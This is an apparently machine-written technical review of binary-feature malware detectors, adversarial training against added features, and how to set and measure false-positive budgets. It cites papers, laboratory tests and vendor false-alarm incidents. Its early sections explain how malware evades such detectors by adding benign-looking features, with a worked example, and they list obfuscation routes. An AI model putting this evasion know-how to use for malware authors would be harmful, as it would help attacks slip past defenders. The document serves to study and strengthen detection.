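# Clean accuracy and false-positive costs of training binary-feature malware detectors against feature addition

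## Binary-feature detectors and training against added features

A malware detector is software that judges whether a program is harmful, preferably before anyone runs it. Many detectors learn from examples. Their makers collect known malicious and legitimate programs, describe each one by its features (such as the system functions it calls and the permissions it requests), and fit a statistical model that separates the two groups. In a binary-feature detector, the description is a list with a 1 for each feature the program has and a 0 for each feature it lacks.

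Malware authors can often evade a binary-feature detector by adding features that are common in legitimate software, without changing the harmful code. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from malware altered in this way. This makes evasion harder, but the detector often flags more legitimate software than before, and anyone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know the size of that increase.

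### From a program to a row of bits

Windows programs come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file normally lists the functions it imports from the operating system's application programming interface (API), for example to open a file or contact a server. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, collected about 54,700 PE files and found 22,761 different API calls in them. They represented each file as a vector with one position per call and a 1 for each call the file contains.

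Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) is the reference design for Android. It reads an app's compiled code and its manifest, a file in which the app declares what it needs from the phone, without running the app. From the manifest it takes the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of the app's components, and the intents it listens for, which are messages that Android passes within and between apps. Malware often listens for BOOT_COMPLETED so that it can start right after a reboot. From the code Drebin takes calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, calls such as getDeviceId() that malware tends to make, and network addresses. The original data produced about 545,000 features.

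Almost all of the features are zero for any given app. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, counted 48 features in the average Drebin app and 62 in the average malicious one. Component names and network addresses make up about 97% of the features, and most of the addresses occur in hardly more than one app. Later work uses the same scheme with very different numbers of features. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, keep the 10,000 most distinctive Drebin features and compare them with RAMDA, a representation with only 379.

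Each bit in the feature vector records only whether a feature is present, however long the vector is. The vector does not show how often a program makes a call, the order of its calls, or whether the code containing a call ever runs. It encodes an unused permission the same way as one the whole program depends on.

### From a score to a verdict

The model turns the vector into a single number, the score. Drebin's model is linear, so the score is the sum of the weights of the app's features. The model learns these weights from the training data. Positive weights count towards "malware" and negative weights towards "legitimate". The detector flags the app if the score is above a threshold *t*.

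A neural network computes its score through several layers of weighted sums, so the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present. The networks in Grosse et al. and Al-Dujaili et al. have two outputs, one for each class, and the larger one determines the label. Since the two class probabilities sum to one, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. This default is convenient, but it isn't chosen to meet a target false-positive rate.

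Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malware through. The invented counts below, for a test on 1,000 programs at one fixed threshold, are enough to define the measures used in the literature.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate programs | 18 | 882 | 900 |

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of legitimate programs that the detector flags | 18 / 900 = 2% |
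| Detection rate | share of malware that the detector flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | share of malware that the detector misses | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Accuracy | share of all programs with a correct verdict | 972 / 1,000 = 97.2% |
| Precision | share of flagged programs that are malware | 90 / 108 = 83.3% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 180 / 208 = 86.5% |

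Some papers call the detection rate the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, and call one minus the FPR the true negative rate (TNR) or specificity. A threshold's operating point is the pair of FPR and detection rate it produces, here 2% and 90%. Arp and colleagues report an operating point of 94% detection at an FPR of 1%.

The same change affects these measures quite differently. If the detector above flagged 36 legitimate programs instead of 18, its FPR would double to 4% and its precision would fall to 71.4%, but its accuracy would only fall from 97.2% to 95.4%. Reporting accuracy alone can therefore hide a doubling of false alarms. Accuracy, precision and F1 also depend on the mix of malware and legitimate programs in the test set. Half of the 7,600 files in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' test set are malware, which is far from the mix that most deployments scan. The base rate (the share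 of scanned programs that are malware) strongly affects how high a false-positive rate is acceptable in a deployment.

### Why the simulated attacker only adds features

An attacker must change the program's feature vector to change the verdict, but the program must still do its harmful work. The better-known attacks on image classifiers don't have this second constraint, because they can slightly change any pixel. Adding a feature usually leaves the program working. Grosse and colleagues restrict their attacker to the manifest, where each new feature takes one extra line and does not interfere with anything the app does. Removing a feature is riskier, because the malware probably needs that permission or call. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, call addition "generally a safe operation" and removal more complicated. *Do Gradient-based Explanations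 Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) considers only addition for the same reason.

A detector with five features and invented weights shows how little the attacker may need. Its threshold is 1.0.

| Feature | Weight | Original malware | After two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send SMS | +2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Listens for BOOT_COMPLETED | +1.0 | 1 | 1 |
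| Calls getDeviceId() | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests the camera | −1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission to read the calendar | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **3.0** | **0.5** |
| **Verdict** | | **malware** | **legitimate** |

The app still sends the same premium SMS messages, but it now also requests access to the camera and calendar, which it never uses. Neither addition alone would have been enough to evade detection (the score would have been 2.0 or 1.5), and both lower the score only because the model has learned negative weights for features typical of legitimate apps.

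Real detectors fail in much the same way. Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 additions, a number small enough that an average app would still look ordinary in size. Against networks with two layers of 200 neurons, their attack turned between 63% and 78% of the malware that the network had detected into malware that it missed, with 11 to 15 added features on average. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, give the results of a public competition held in 2025, where the vectors had 1,461,078 positions. The plain Drebin model detected 77.3% of unaltered malware there. Once the attacker could change 25 features, it detected 0.5%, or about 6 samples out of 1,250. (The competition's attacker could also remove features of some types, so addition alone may do a little less damage than that.)

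The cap of 20 or 25 is the perturbation bound, the largest number of features that the simulated attacker may change. It is a modelling choice, and results at one bound are weak evidence about results at another.

Restricting attackers to adding features is also a modelling choice. *StratDef* (2022) lists ways to remove or hide a feature while keeping the program working, either by rewriting the code to do the same thing another way or by encrypting API calls and network addresses so that the detector's parser can't find them. Demontis and colleagues model a second, stronger attacker who can also remove features from the code. *More Is Never Less* (2026) still assumes addition only, acknowledging that removal and obfuscation are feasible but treating them as out of scope. The assumption reasonably describes what is easy for an attacker, but a detector that withstands added features may still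 fail against an attacker who patiently rewrites code.

Most of these attacks work in feature space, meaning that they edit the feature vector and assume some working program has the resulting vector, though sometimes none does. Problem-space attacks edit the program itself and then extract its features again, which is slower but closer to what a malware author would have to do.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

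Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is large when the model is confidently wrong. Adversarial training adds a step before each adjustment. For each malware sample in the current batch, the trainer looks for the permitted alteration that gives the current model the highest loss. The model then learns from the altered sample, still labelled as malware. Each adjustment slightly changes the model and its weak points, so the trainer searches again for the next batch. Bostani and colleagues distinguish this from the simpler adversarial re-training, which adds altered samples from an attack to the original training set.

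Al-Dujaili and colleagues write the problem for a batch of *s* programs, of which the first *r* are malware, as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{s}\left[\;\sum_{i=1}^{r}\;\max_{\bar{x}_i\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,\bar{x}_i,1)\;+\sum_{i=r+1}^{s}L(\theta,x_i,0)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *L* is the loss, and the labels 1 and 0 mean malware and legitimate software. The set *S*(*x*) contains every vector that the attacker can reach from *x* by adding features, including *x* itself. In a space of three features, malware at [1,0,0] can stay unchanged or become [1,1,0], [1,0,1] or [1,1,1], while malware at [0,1,1] can only stay unchanged or become [1,1,1]. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who picks the vector in *S*(*x*) with the highest loss, and the outer "min" represents the defender, who chooses θ to minimize that loss. This version has no perturbation bound, but other work limits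 *S*(*x*) to vectors that differ from *x* in at most a given number of features.

Nobody can carry out the inner search exactly. A program with 60 of the 22,761 Windows features has 2 to the power of 22,701 reachable versions. Trainers therefore use an attack method that finds a bad case quickly, without a guarantee that it is the worst one. The common methods all start from the gradient, which estimates for each feature how much the model's loss or output would change if that feature changed slightly. Six names recur in the results:

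- **dFGSM** (fast gradient sign method, deterministic rounding) takes small fractional steps that raise the loss, then rounds every feature to 0 or 1 at a fixed cut-off.
- **rFGSM** takes the same steps but rounds each feature at a random cut-off.
- **BGA** (bit gradient ascent) switches on, at each step, all the absent features with a large enough share in the gradient.
- **BCA** (bit coordinate ascent) switches on one feature per step, the one that promises the largest rise in loss.
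- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) is the general scheme of repeated gradient steps, each followed by a return to the nearest permitted vector.
- **JSMA** (Jacobian-based saliency map attack) ranks features by how strongly each pushes the model's output towards the wanted class, and changes the top-ranked ones.

The first four methods come from Al-Dujaili and colleagues and never remove a feature. The attack from Grosse and colleagues is an addition-only variant of JSMA that tries to increase the "legitimate" output directly rather than the loss. The choice of method affects what the model learns, because some methods find much harder cases than others. Bostani and colleagues compared PGD and JSMA on a Drebin network and found that PGD's altered samples fooled it with higher confidence. That confidence rose as the perturbation bound grew, while the confidence for JSMA's samples hardly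 changed.

The "max" in the formula applies only to the malware term, so legitimate programs enter training unaltered. As Grosse and colleagues point out, an honest developer gains nothing from having an app flagged, so there is no attacker to simulate for that class. In the setup of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, altered versions replace all the malware in every batch, while Bostani and colleagues alter a chosen fraction of it, from 10% to 100%. This one-sided design is common but not universal, since the training algorithm printed in *DeepTrust* applies its changes to whole batches without separating the classes. Where the design is one-sided, the model trains on malware that has been moved towards legitimate software but on no altered legitimate software, and the explanation of the extra false positives begins with this difference.

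## Setting the false-positive budget

A false-positive budget is the highest false-positive rate, or the most false alarms in a given period, that a deployment can tolerate. It depends on how many files the detector scans, what share of them is malware, and how much harm each false alarm causes. These are properties of the deployment, not the model, so the same detector can suit one deployment and be useless in another.

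### From files scanned to a tolerable rate

Take a service that scans one million new files a day, of which one in a thousand is malicious. (These volumes are illustrative.) A day's files then contain 1,000 malicious and 999,000 legitimate programs. At an FPR of 1%, the detector flags 9,990 of the legitimate ones. Precision follows from three rates:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

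Here π is the base rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the FPR. The numerator is the share of all scanned files that the detector flags correctly, and the second term of the denominator is the share that it flags wrongly. With a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 1%, this gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%, so about eleven out of every twelve alerts are false.

The last column below shows how many people the service would need to review the false alarms, assuming five minutes per alarm and an eight-hour day.

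| FPR | False alarms per day | Malware flagged per day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8.3% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47.4% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90.0% | 1 |

Holding the detection rate at 90% makes the stricter settings look better than they are, because raising the threshold also lets more malware through. The increase depends on the detector and can be large.

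Running the arithmetic backwards gives the budget. If the staff can review *B* false alarms a day and the service scans *N* files a day, the FPR must satisfy

$$F\le\frac{B}{N(1-\pi)}$$

A team with time for 50 false alarms a day could therefore accept an FPR of about 0.005%. A team that cares more about the quality of its alerts can start from a minimum precision *P* instead:

$$F\le\frac{\pi D\,(1-P)}{(1-\pi)\,P}$$

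For the service above, a precision of 50% requires an FPR of at most about 0.09%, and a precision of 90% requires at most about 0.01%. When the base rate is low, half of the alerts are false once the FPR reaches roughly the base rate times the detection rate. If 0.1% of the files are malware and the detector has an FPR of 1%, most alerts will be false even if it catches every malicious file.

The base rate deserves as much scrutiny as the FPR. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites a ratio of 80 benign files to each malicious one on a network. At that ratio, a detector with 90% detection and a 1% FPR would have a precision of 53%, compared with 8% in the example above. On a test set that is half malware, like the one Al-Dujaili and colleagues used, its precision would be 99%.

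The lower of two thresholds is worth choosing if the extra detections prevent more damage than the extra false alarms cause. A security team that considers a missed infection 100 times as bad as a false alarm should accept up to 100 extra false alarms for each extra detection.

The harm from a false alarm is hard to put into one number because much of it falls on people other than the analyst, whose minutes are easy to count. AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* describes users who waste time cleaning uninfected computers and developers whose programs nobody trusts after an antivirus product flags them. One customer's report can also create a good deal of engineering and support work for the vendor, according to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026).

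### Stated targets

Nguyen and colleagues say production systems should have an FPR of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or lower. In the illustrative service, those rates would produce 999 and 10 false alarms a day. Arp and colleagues reported Drebin's detection rate at an FPR of 1%, ten times that maximum. There is no agreed standard, though. The targets that Nguyen and colleagues found in published work range from 0.1% down to 0.00002%, the lowest of which would produce one false alarm every five days in the illustrative service.

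Other practitioners don't name a figure. In text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a Microsoft Defender employee writing in a personal capacity describes the task as catching as much malware as possible while keeping errors low. Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Zipf-Gramming*, argue against a single target. They built a fast model, used by the US federal government for several years, that classifies files by the short byte sequences they contain. They recommend that each user adjust the threshold, because some want to prevent infections while others conduct forensic investigations and want to find anything that might be malware.

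A forensic examiner can tolerate many more false alarms than an antivirus product that blocks files automatically on millions of computers. In a forensic examination, the collection of files is limited, someone will review the results anyway, and a false alarm does not stop anyone's program from running.

### How a testing laboratory penalises false alarms

Independent testing laboratories give vendors another reason to keep false alarms low. In March 2026, for its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 recent malware samples and had them scan and execute a set of clean files. Its grades, from highest to lowest, are Advanced+, Advanced, Standard and Tested.

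| Product | False alarms | Malware missed, of 10,000 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 2 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 3 | 7 | Advanced+ |
| Bitdefender | 4 | 6 | Advanced+ |
| Total Defense, VIPRE | 4 | 9 | Advanced+ |
| G Data | 5 | 6 | Advanced+ |
| Trend Micro | 8 | 91 | Tested |
| Avast, AVG, Norton | 9 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Fortect | 10 | 5 | Advanced+ |
| McAfee | 14 | 3 | Advanced, lowered |
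| ESET | 16 | 7 | Advanced, lowered |
| Quick Heal | 16 | 50 | Tested, lowered |
| F-Secure, TotalAV | 19 | 2 | Advanced, lowered |
| Sophos | 19 | 41 | Tested, lowered |
| Malwarebytes | 23 | 41 | Tested, lowered |
| K7 | 24 | 41 | Tested, lowered |
| Panda | 54 | 83 | Tested |

A product can raise up to ten false alarms without its grade dropping. With 11 to 20, the grade drops one level, with 21 to 40 it drops two, and with more than 40 the product gets the lowest grade however well it protects. F-Secure and TotalAV missed only two samples, fewer than any other product, but lost the top grade because of their 19 false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) also lowered awards for high false-alarm rates.

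Across these products, more false alarms did not mean better protection. Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms and missed three samples, while Panda had the most and missed 83. A vendor adjusting one detector's threshold must trade false alarms against missed malware, but a better detector can reduce both.

These counts can't be converted into false-positive rates because neither the test report nor the appendix on false alarms gives the size of the clean set, which AV-Comparatives calls representative and independently collected. Nineteen false alarms would be 0.19% of 10,000 files but 0.0019% of a million. The laboratory also counts several alarms on the same application as one, and excludes cracks, licence-key generators and files that nobody uses any more. It acknowledges that no complete collection of legitimate software exists and that only the comparison between products is meaningful.

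The appendix lists excuses that vendors have offered for false alarms: the flagged program was too new, had few users, existed only in Chinese, crashed under certain conditions, or was also flagged by other vendors' products. AV-Comparatives rejects such arguments, noting that almost every clean program would qualify as malware at some point if vendors applied them consistently. A clean test set for a new detector should include unusual legitimate programs because the deployed detector will have to classify them, though anyone assembling the set will be tempted to exclude them for the same reasons.

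### False alarms on files that everyone has

An FPR normally counts each legitimate file once, so a Windows component has the same weight as a hobbyist's tool with 50 users, although a false alarm on the component can affect almost every customer. AV-Comparatives estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged program, on a five-level scale from fewer than a hundred to hundreds of thousands or millions, but it publishes these estimates for information and does not base its ratings solely on them. False alarms at the highest level are rare in its tests because vendors usually put such files on an allow-list (a list of files known to be safe) or correct the error very quickly.

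When the error does get through, it can do more harm than thousands of alarms on obscure programs. On 30 April 2026, an update made Microsoft Defender identify two DigiCert root certificates, which computers use to check that websites and signed programs are genuine, as a trojan. *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (iTnews, 2026) reports that Defender quarantined the certificates and that some users thought malware had infected their machines. Azerbaijan's computer emergency response team warned in *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026) that the error could disrupt secure web connections and the verification of signed software. According to *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), Microsoft corrected the detection and told DigiCert that Microsoft's own detection logic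 was at fault. DigiCert's statement doesn't include the number of affected computers.

Defender had made a similar error in November 2025, when it flagged harmless activity in two standard Windows processes, powershell.exe and svchost.exe. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports repeated notifications on affected computers and says the error may have stopped webcams from working. The university describes the impact as widespread and believes other organisations had the same problem, but it gives no count either.

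On 13 June 2025, a Bitdefender rule written to catch the Poweliks malware family mistakenly matched a new compatibility script in a Windows update, and the product may have blocked that script on "some endpoints". According to Bitdefender's *False positive detection for powershell scripts* (2025), monitoring showed a spike in detections at 00:35 UTC, engineers found the cause at 02:50, and the company released a corrected rule at 03:58. It reported no data loss and no interruption beyond the script itself.

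Three and a half hours is a fast response, but a faulty rule can do damage in far less time. In an older case, a faulty Webroot rule spread for only 13 minutes, but it quarantined Windows system files and left users around the world with unusable computers, as iTnews described in *Webroot bricks Windows PCs after flagging system files as malware*.

None of these reports involves adversarial training, and the faults came from detection rules and threat-intelligence updates. But a learned model can make the same kind of mistake with little effect on its average FPR. One wrongly flagged system file in a test set of 100,000 legitimate programs adds only 0.001 percentage points. Besides meeting an FPR limit, a deployed detector must therefore raise no alarms on a fixed list of operating-system files and widely used programs, which the vendor checks before every release.

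False alarms can also make people less willing to believe correct warnings. Defender once reported suspicious files created by the file manager Q-Dir, and the program's developer called the warnings a false alarm. But attackers had planted malware in the installers on his official website, according to Cnews.cz's *Oblíbený správce souborů pro Windows a utilita pro řazení ikon obsahovaly malware*. It is unknown whether earlier false alarms influenced the developer, but his explanation was plausible because detectors often flag legitimate software.

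### One detector at two settings

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) works out false-positive budgets for two very different users of the same detector. The detector examines packages of Python source code, not compiled programs or Android apps. Most of its features are counts, such as how often the code calls a particular function, and its model combines many decision trees. Its error rates are therefore weak evidence about binary-feature detectors, but the budgets arise in the same way.

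The first user is the team that maintains PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives. In interviews that Montaruli and colleagues cite, maintainers said they could spend about 20 minutes a week on alerts, and the same research suggests that each alert takes about one minute. The team could therefore handle roughly 20 false alarms a week, or 2.9 a day. PyPI received about 2,480 legitimate releases a day during the study, so the highest tolerable FPR is just under 0.12%.

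Montaruli and colleagues set the detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Over 37 days it raised 81 false alarms, which they report as 2.18 a day, and found 92 of 216 malicious packages. Its precision was 53%. At a minute each, reviewing the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, which is within the maintainers' limit. But maintainers would also have to review the true alerts, because they can't tell them from false alarms without looking. Reviewing all the alerts would take 33 minutes a week.

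The second user is a multinational software company that wanted to monitor the 584 outside packages some of its products depend on. These had only 1,596 releases in the same 37 days. The company cared more about catching an attack than about saving a few minutes of review, so Montaruli and colleagues chose a threshold that had caught about 90% of the malware on PyPI at an FPR of 10%. That threshold produced 46 false alarms, or 1.24 a day, which was fewer than PyPI had, even though the company's nominal FPR was a hundred times higher.

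The company's actual FPR was 2.9%, well below the nominal 10%, probably because its dependencies were established packages, which look less suspicious than the average new upload to PyPI. An FPR depends on both the detector and the population of files, so anyone who applies the detector to a different population has to measure it again. None of the company's packages was malicious, so the trial measured false positives at the 10% setting but could not show how much malware that setting would catch.

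For the PyPI results, the last column below gives the extra false alarms per additional piece of malware found as the threshold falls from one row to the next.

| FPR setting | False alarms in 37 days | Malware found, of 216 | Extra false alarms per extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | |
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 3 |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 8 |
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 523 |
| 30% | 27,478 | 208 | 1,527 |

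Raising the false-positive budget from 0.1% to 1% nearly doubles the malware found and adds eight false alarms for each additional malicious package detected. A repository with a little more staff would have good reason to accept that tradeoff. Going from 1% to 10% is hard to justify for PyPI, since it adds more than 8,000 false alarms and only 16 detections. For the company, the same increase added only 44 false alarms in five weeks, because it scanned so few files.

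Montaruli and colleagues also applied adversarial training to this detector. Their simulated attacker goes well beyond feature addition by rewriting the source code, for instance to encode suspicious text, express function calls in unusual ways and insert useless code. They compared the detectors at an FPR of 1%, so any loss in clean performance should appear mainly as missed malware rather than more false alarms.

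On a benchmark dataset, adversarial training raised detection of rewritten malware from 24.3% to 86.8%, while detection of unaltered malware stayed about the same (95.3% before, 95.6% after). In a harder test on an 80-day stream of 122,398 real PyPI releases, the baseline detector found 242 of 354 malicious packages and the adversarially trained detector found 246, each with 1,210 false alarms. The latter found six more obfuscated packages and two fewer unobfuscated ones.

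This small gain depended on how many altered packages went into the training. The detector that found 246 malicious packages had trained on the fifth of the altered packages that the model still scored as most malicious. When trained on all of them, it found only 146, and every other share that Montaruli and colleagues tried also did worse than the baseline. At the worst setting, adversarial training reduced detections by more than a quarter. They picked the best share on the same 80-day stream, so the 246 is somewhat optimistic. The advantage persisted on the later 37-day stream, where the adversarially trained detector found 153 malicious packages and the baseline found 147. After both had also learned from the earlier stream, they found 180 and 167, respectively.

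### The budget of a product and the budget of one model

The targets and laboratory results above mostly concern whole products, whereas a research paper usually reports the FPR of a single model. A product can remove some of its model's false alarms before a user sees them by checking an allow-list or the file's reputation, which depends on how widely people use the file and whether a trusted developer has signed it. text/plain advises software developers who want to avoid false alarms to sign every file they can, so that security products can recognise the file's good reputation.

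The AV-Comparatives results suggest how much the parts of a product outside its detection engine can affect false positives. Fortect, F-Secure and TotalAV all use Avira's detection engine. Fortect had 10 false alarms, and the other two had the same 10 plus 9 more. AV-Comparatives does not say what caused this difference, but its general list of possible reasons includes internal settings, allow-lists, cloud services, additional engines and delays in passing updates to licensees.

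If a product has a false-positive budget of 0.01% and its allow-list removes 90% of the model's false alarms, the model may run at an FPR of 0.1%. In the illustrative service of one million files, the model would raise 999 false alarms a day and users would see about 100. But a product with several detectors has to divide its budget among them. Ten components with an FPR of 0.01% each could together reach 0.1% if no two of them flagged the same file.

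The 90% in this example is an assumption that a deployer has to test. An allow-list works for known files, so it will remove few of a model's false alarms if they fall mainly on new and rare software. Many allow-lists are also online services, and AV-Comparatives warns that false-positive rates can be higher when a computer has no connection. These checks don't always protect well-known files either. Defender, for example, has made errors with DigiCert's certificates and Windows's own processes.

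Whoever sets the budget also has to define what counts as a false alarm. Windows SmartScreen may interrupt a program's launch just because few people have used the program, without labeling it malicious, and the user can continue. Companies sometimes use security software to block harmless programs that their policies forbid. Neither is strictly a false detection, although the user may be just as annoyed.

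A model with an FPR above 0.1% can therefore still be fit for deployment if the product around it removes enough of its false alarms. If adversarial training doubles the model's FPR, users see twice as many false alarms only if the allow-list removes the same share as before. That share may change because the additional false alarms may fall on different programs, so a deployer needs to count false alarms both before and after the allow-list is applied.

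## Measuring the cost at the same false-positive rate

An adversarially trained detector that flags twice as many legitimate programs as the baseline may have become worse at telling malware from legitimate software. Or it may only give every program a slightly higher score, in which case raising the threshold removes the extra false alarms and the detector still finds as much malware as the baseline. A matched-FPR comparison distinguishes these cases by setting both detectors to the same false-positive rate and comparing how much malware they find.

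### The procedure

1. Fix the false-positive budget before looking at any results.
2. Score a set of legitimate programs that neither detector has trained on, and set each detector's threshold so that it flags no more than the budgeted share of them.
3. Apply both thresholds, unchanged, to a separate set of newer programs, and record the FPR that each detector actually produces there.
4. Compare the detection rates on the newer set, first for unaltered malware and then for malware altered to evade the detector.
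5. Train both detectors several more times with different random seeds, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each run.

In step 2, with 100,000 held-out programs and a budget of 0.1%, up to 100 programs may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the 101st-highest score. This works badly with small sets. With 10,000 programs and a budget of 0.01%, only one program may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the second-highest score. On average, about two in every 10,000 new programs from the same source would score above it, double the budget.

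Ties are another practical problem, because no threshold can separate programs with the same score. Programs with identical feature vectors get identical scores, and neural networks can create more ties by rounding very confident outputs to exactly 1. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) preserves the order of such outputs by using the network's raw values before it converts them to probabilities. The same precaution makes sense here because a strict false-positive budget depends on the order of the highest scores.

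### Shifted scores and lost separation

Suppose a baseline detector's scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each class and a mean of 0 for legitimate programs and 4 for malware. The detector flags every program that scores above 2. The table compares it with two invented detectors that adversarial training might produce. One adds 0.5 to every score. The other raises only the scores of legitimate programs, by 0.4, so the gap between the class means falls from 4.0 to 3.6.

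| | Baseline | Shifted scores | Lost separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of legitimate programs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean score of malware | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| FPR at threshold 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Detection rate at threshold 2 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Threshold that gives an FPR of 0.01% | 3.72 | 4.22 | 4.12 |
| Detection rate at an FPR of 0.01% | 61% | 61% | 45% |

At the old threshold, the detector with shifted scores has the most false alarms, nearly three times as many as the baseline. Raising its threshold by 0.5 makes it identical to the baseline. The detector with lost separation looks slightly better at the old threshold, but no threshold gives it the baseline's performance.

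A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve makes the difference visible. It plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold, so changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve without changing the curve itself. Shifting all the scores leaves the curve where it was, as does any other rescaling that keeps them in the same order. Losing separation lowers the curve. With these distributions, the curve has the equation

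$$D=\Phi\left(d-\Phi^{-1}(1-F)\right)$$

Here *D* is the detection rate, *F* the FPR and *d* the gap between the class means. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value, and its inverse turns a share back into a value. These are some points on the two curves:

| FPR | Detection rate, gap 4.0 (baseline and shifted scores) | Detection rate, gap 3.6 (lost separation) | Difference in percentage points |
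|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0.7 |
| 1% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 69.5% | 12.4 |
| 0.01% | 61.1% | 45.3% | 15.8 |
| 0.001% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 14.2 |

At an FPR of 0.01%, the detector loses about a quarter of its detections, but accuracy and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) change little. With the threshold halfway between the class means, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 96.4%. The AUC, the probability that a random malware sample scores higher than a random legitimate program, falls from 0.998 to 0.995. The loss is also hard to see on the usual ROC plot, where FPRs below 1% occupy the leftmost hundredth of the graph, but a logarithmic FPR axis makes it visible.

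The same distinction matters for robust accuracy. Suppose an attack lowers the malware's mean score under the baseline to 1.5. At threshold 2, the baseline detects 31% of the altered malware. The detector with shifted scores gives the same malware a mean of 2.0 and detects 50%, so it appears more robust. When both thresholds are set to give an FPR of 2.3%, both detectors catch 31%. Lowering the baseline's threshold to 1.5 would have produced the same apparent gain without any adversarial training. Therefore, when robust accuracy and false positives both rise at an unchanged threshold, part of the gain in robust accuracy may be equivalent to lowering the baseline's threshold.

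Real scores may not be normally distributed, and real ROC curves can cross. Nguyen and colleagues tested a logistic regression on 94,225 binary features, each recording whether a file contains a particular eight-byte sequence. Its accuracy was 94.7%, slightly above the 94.0% of a group of decision-tree models on the same test files. But at thresholds set for an FPR of 0.1%, the tree models detected 69.5% of the malware and the logistic regression detected none. A good result at the default threshold, or at an FPR of 1%, doesn't guarantee any detection at a stricter FPR limit.

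A group of unfamiliar legitimate programs can have a similar effect. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. When the legitimate programs came from build tools it had seen in training, MalConv detected 99.9% of malware at an FPR of 0.1%. When they came from build tools held out of training, it gave 18% of them a score above 0.999 and detected no malware at any FPR target of 1% or below, although its AUC was still 0.958. A decision-tree model that used structural features of the files detected 99.2% of malware in the same test, so the choice of features made a large difference.

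### Target and realised false-positive rates

Many researchers draw a ROC curve for the test set, find the point with the desired FPR, and report the detection rate there. This method assumes they know which threshold will give that FPR on new files, which a deployer can't know. Nguyen and colleagues argued in 2021 that in all the earlier malware detection work they knew of, researchers had either made this mistake or not explained how they set their thresholds.

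Nguyen and colleagues used the two largest public collections available to them. EMBER2018 has 600,000 labelled Windows files for training and 200,000 for testing, half of them malicious, and all the test files appeared later than the training files. SOREL-20M, from the security company Sophos, has 20 million files, including 2.5 million for validation and 4.2 million for testing. They set each threshold on validation data, applied it to the test set, and recorded the FPR and the detection rate. EMBER2018 has no validation set, so they made one from the training data by cross-validation, holding out each part in turn. As a safety margin, they aimed for 90% of each target FPR.

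Each cell gives the realised FPR, then the detection rate.

| Model and dataset | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, EMBER2018 | 1.81%, 88.1% | 0.155%, 69.5% | 0.008%, 48.9% |
| Logistic regression, EMBER2018 | 0.96%, 77.8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Decision trees, SOREL-20M | 1.18%, 80.6% | 0.149%, 52.6% | 0.004%, 23.0% |
| Neural networks, SOREL-20M | 0.87%, 97.8% | 0.097%, 94.4% | 0.009%, 90.2% |

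Despite the margin, the trees on EMBER2018 had an FPR of about 1.8% against a target of 1%. The validation files came from the training period and the test files from a later one, which probably explains much of the gap. The neural networks stayed within all their targets. Setting the threshold on the test set instead of the validation set could change the estimated detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms. This error generally grew as the FPR fell, and it also grew when Nguyen and colleagues discarded most of the validation data.

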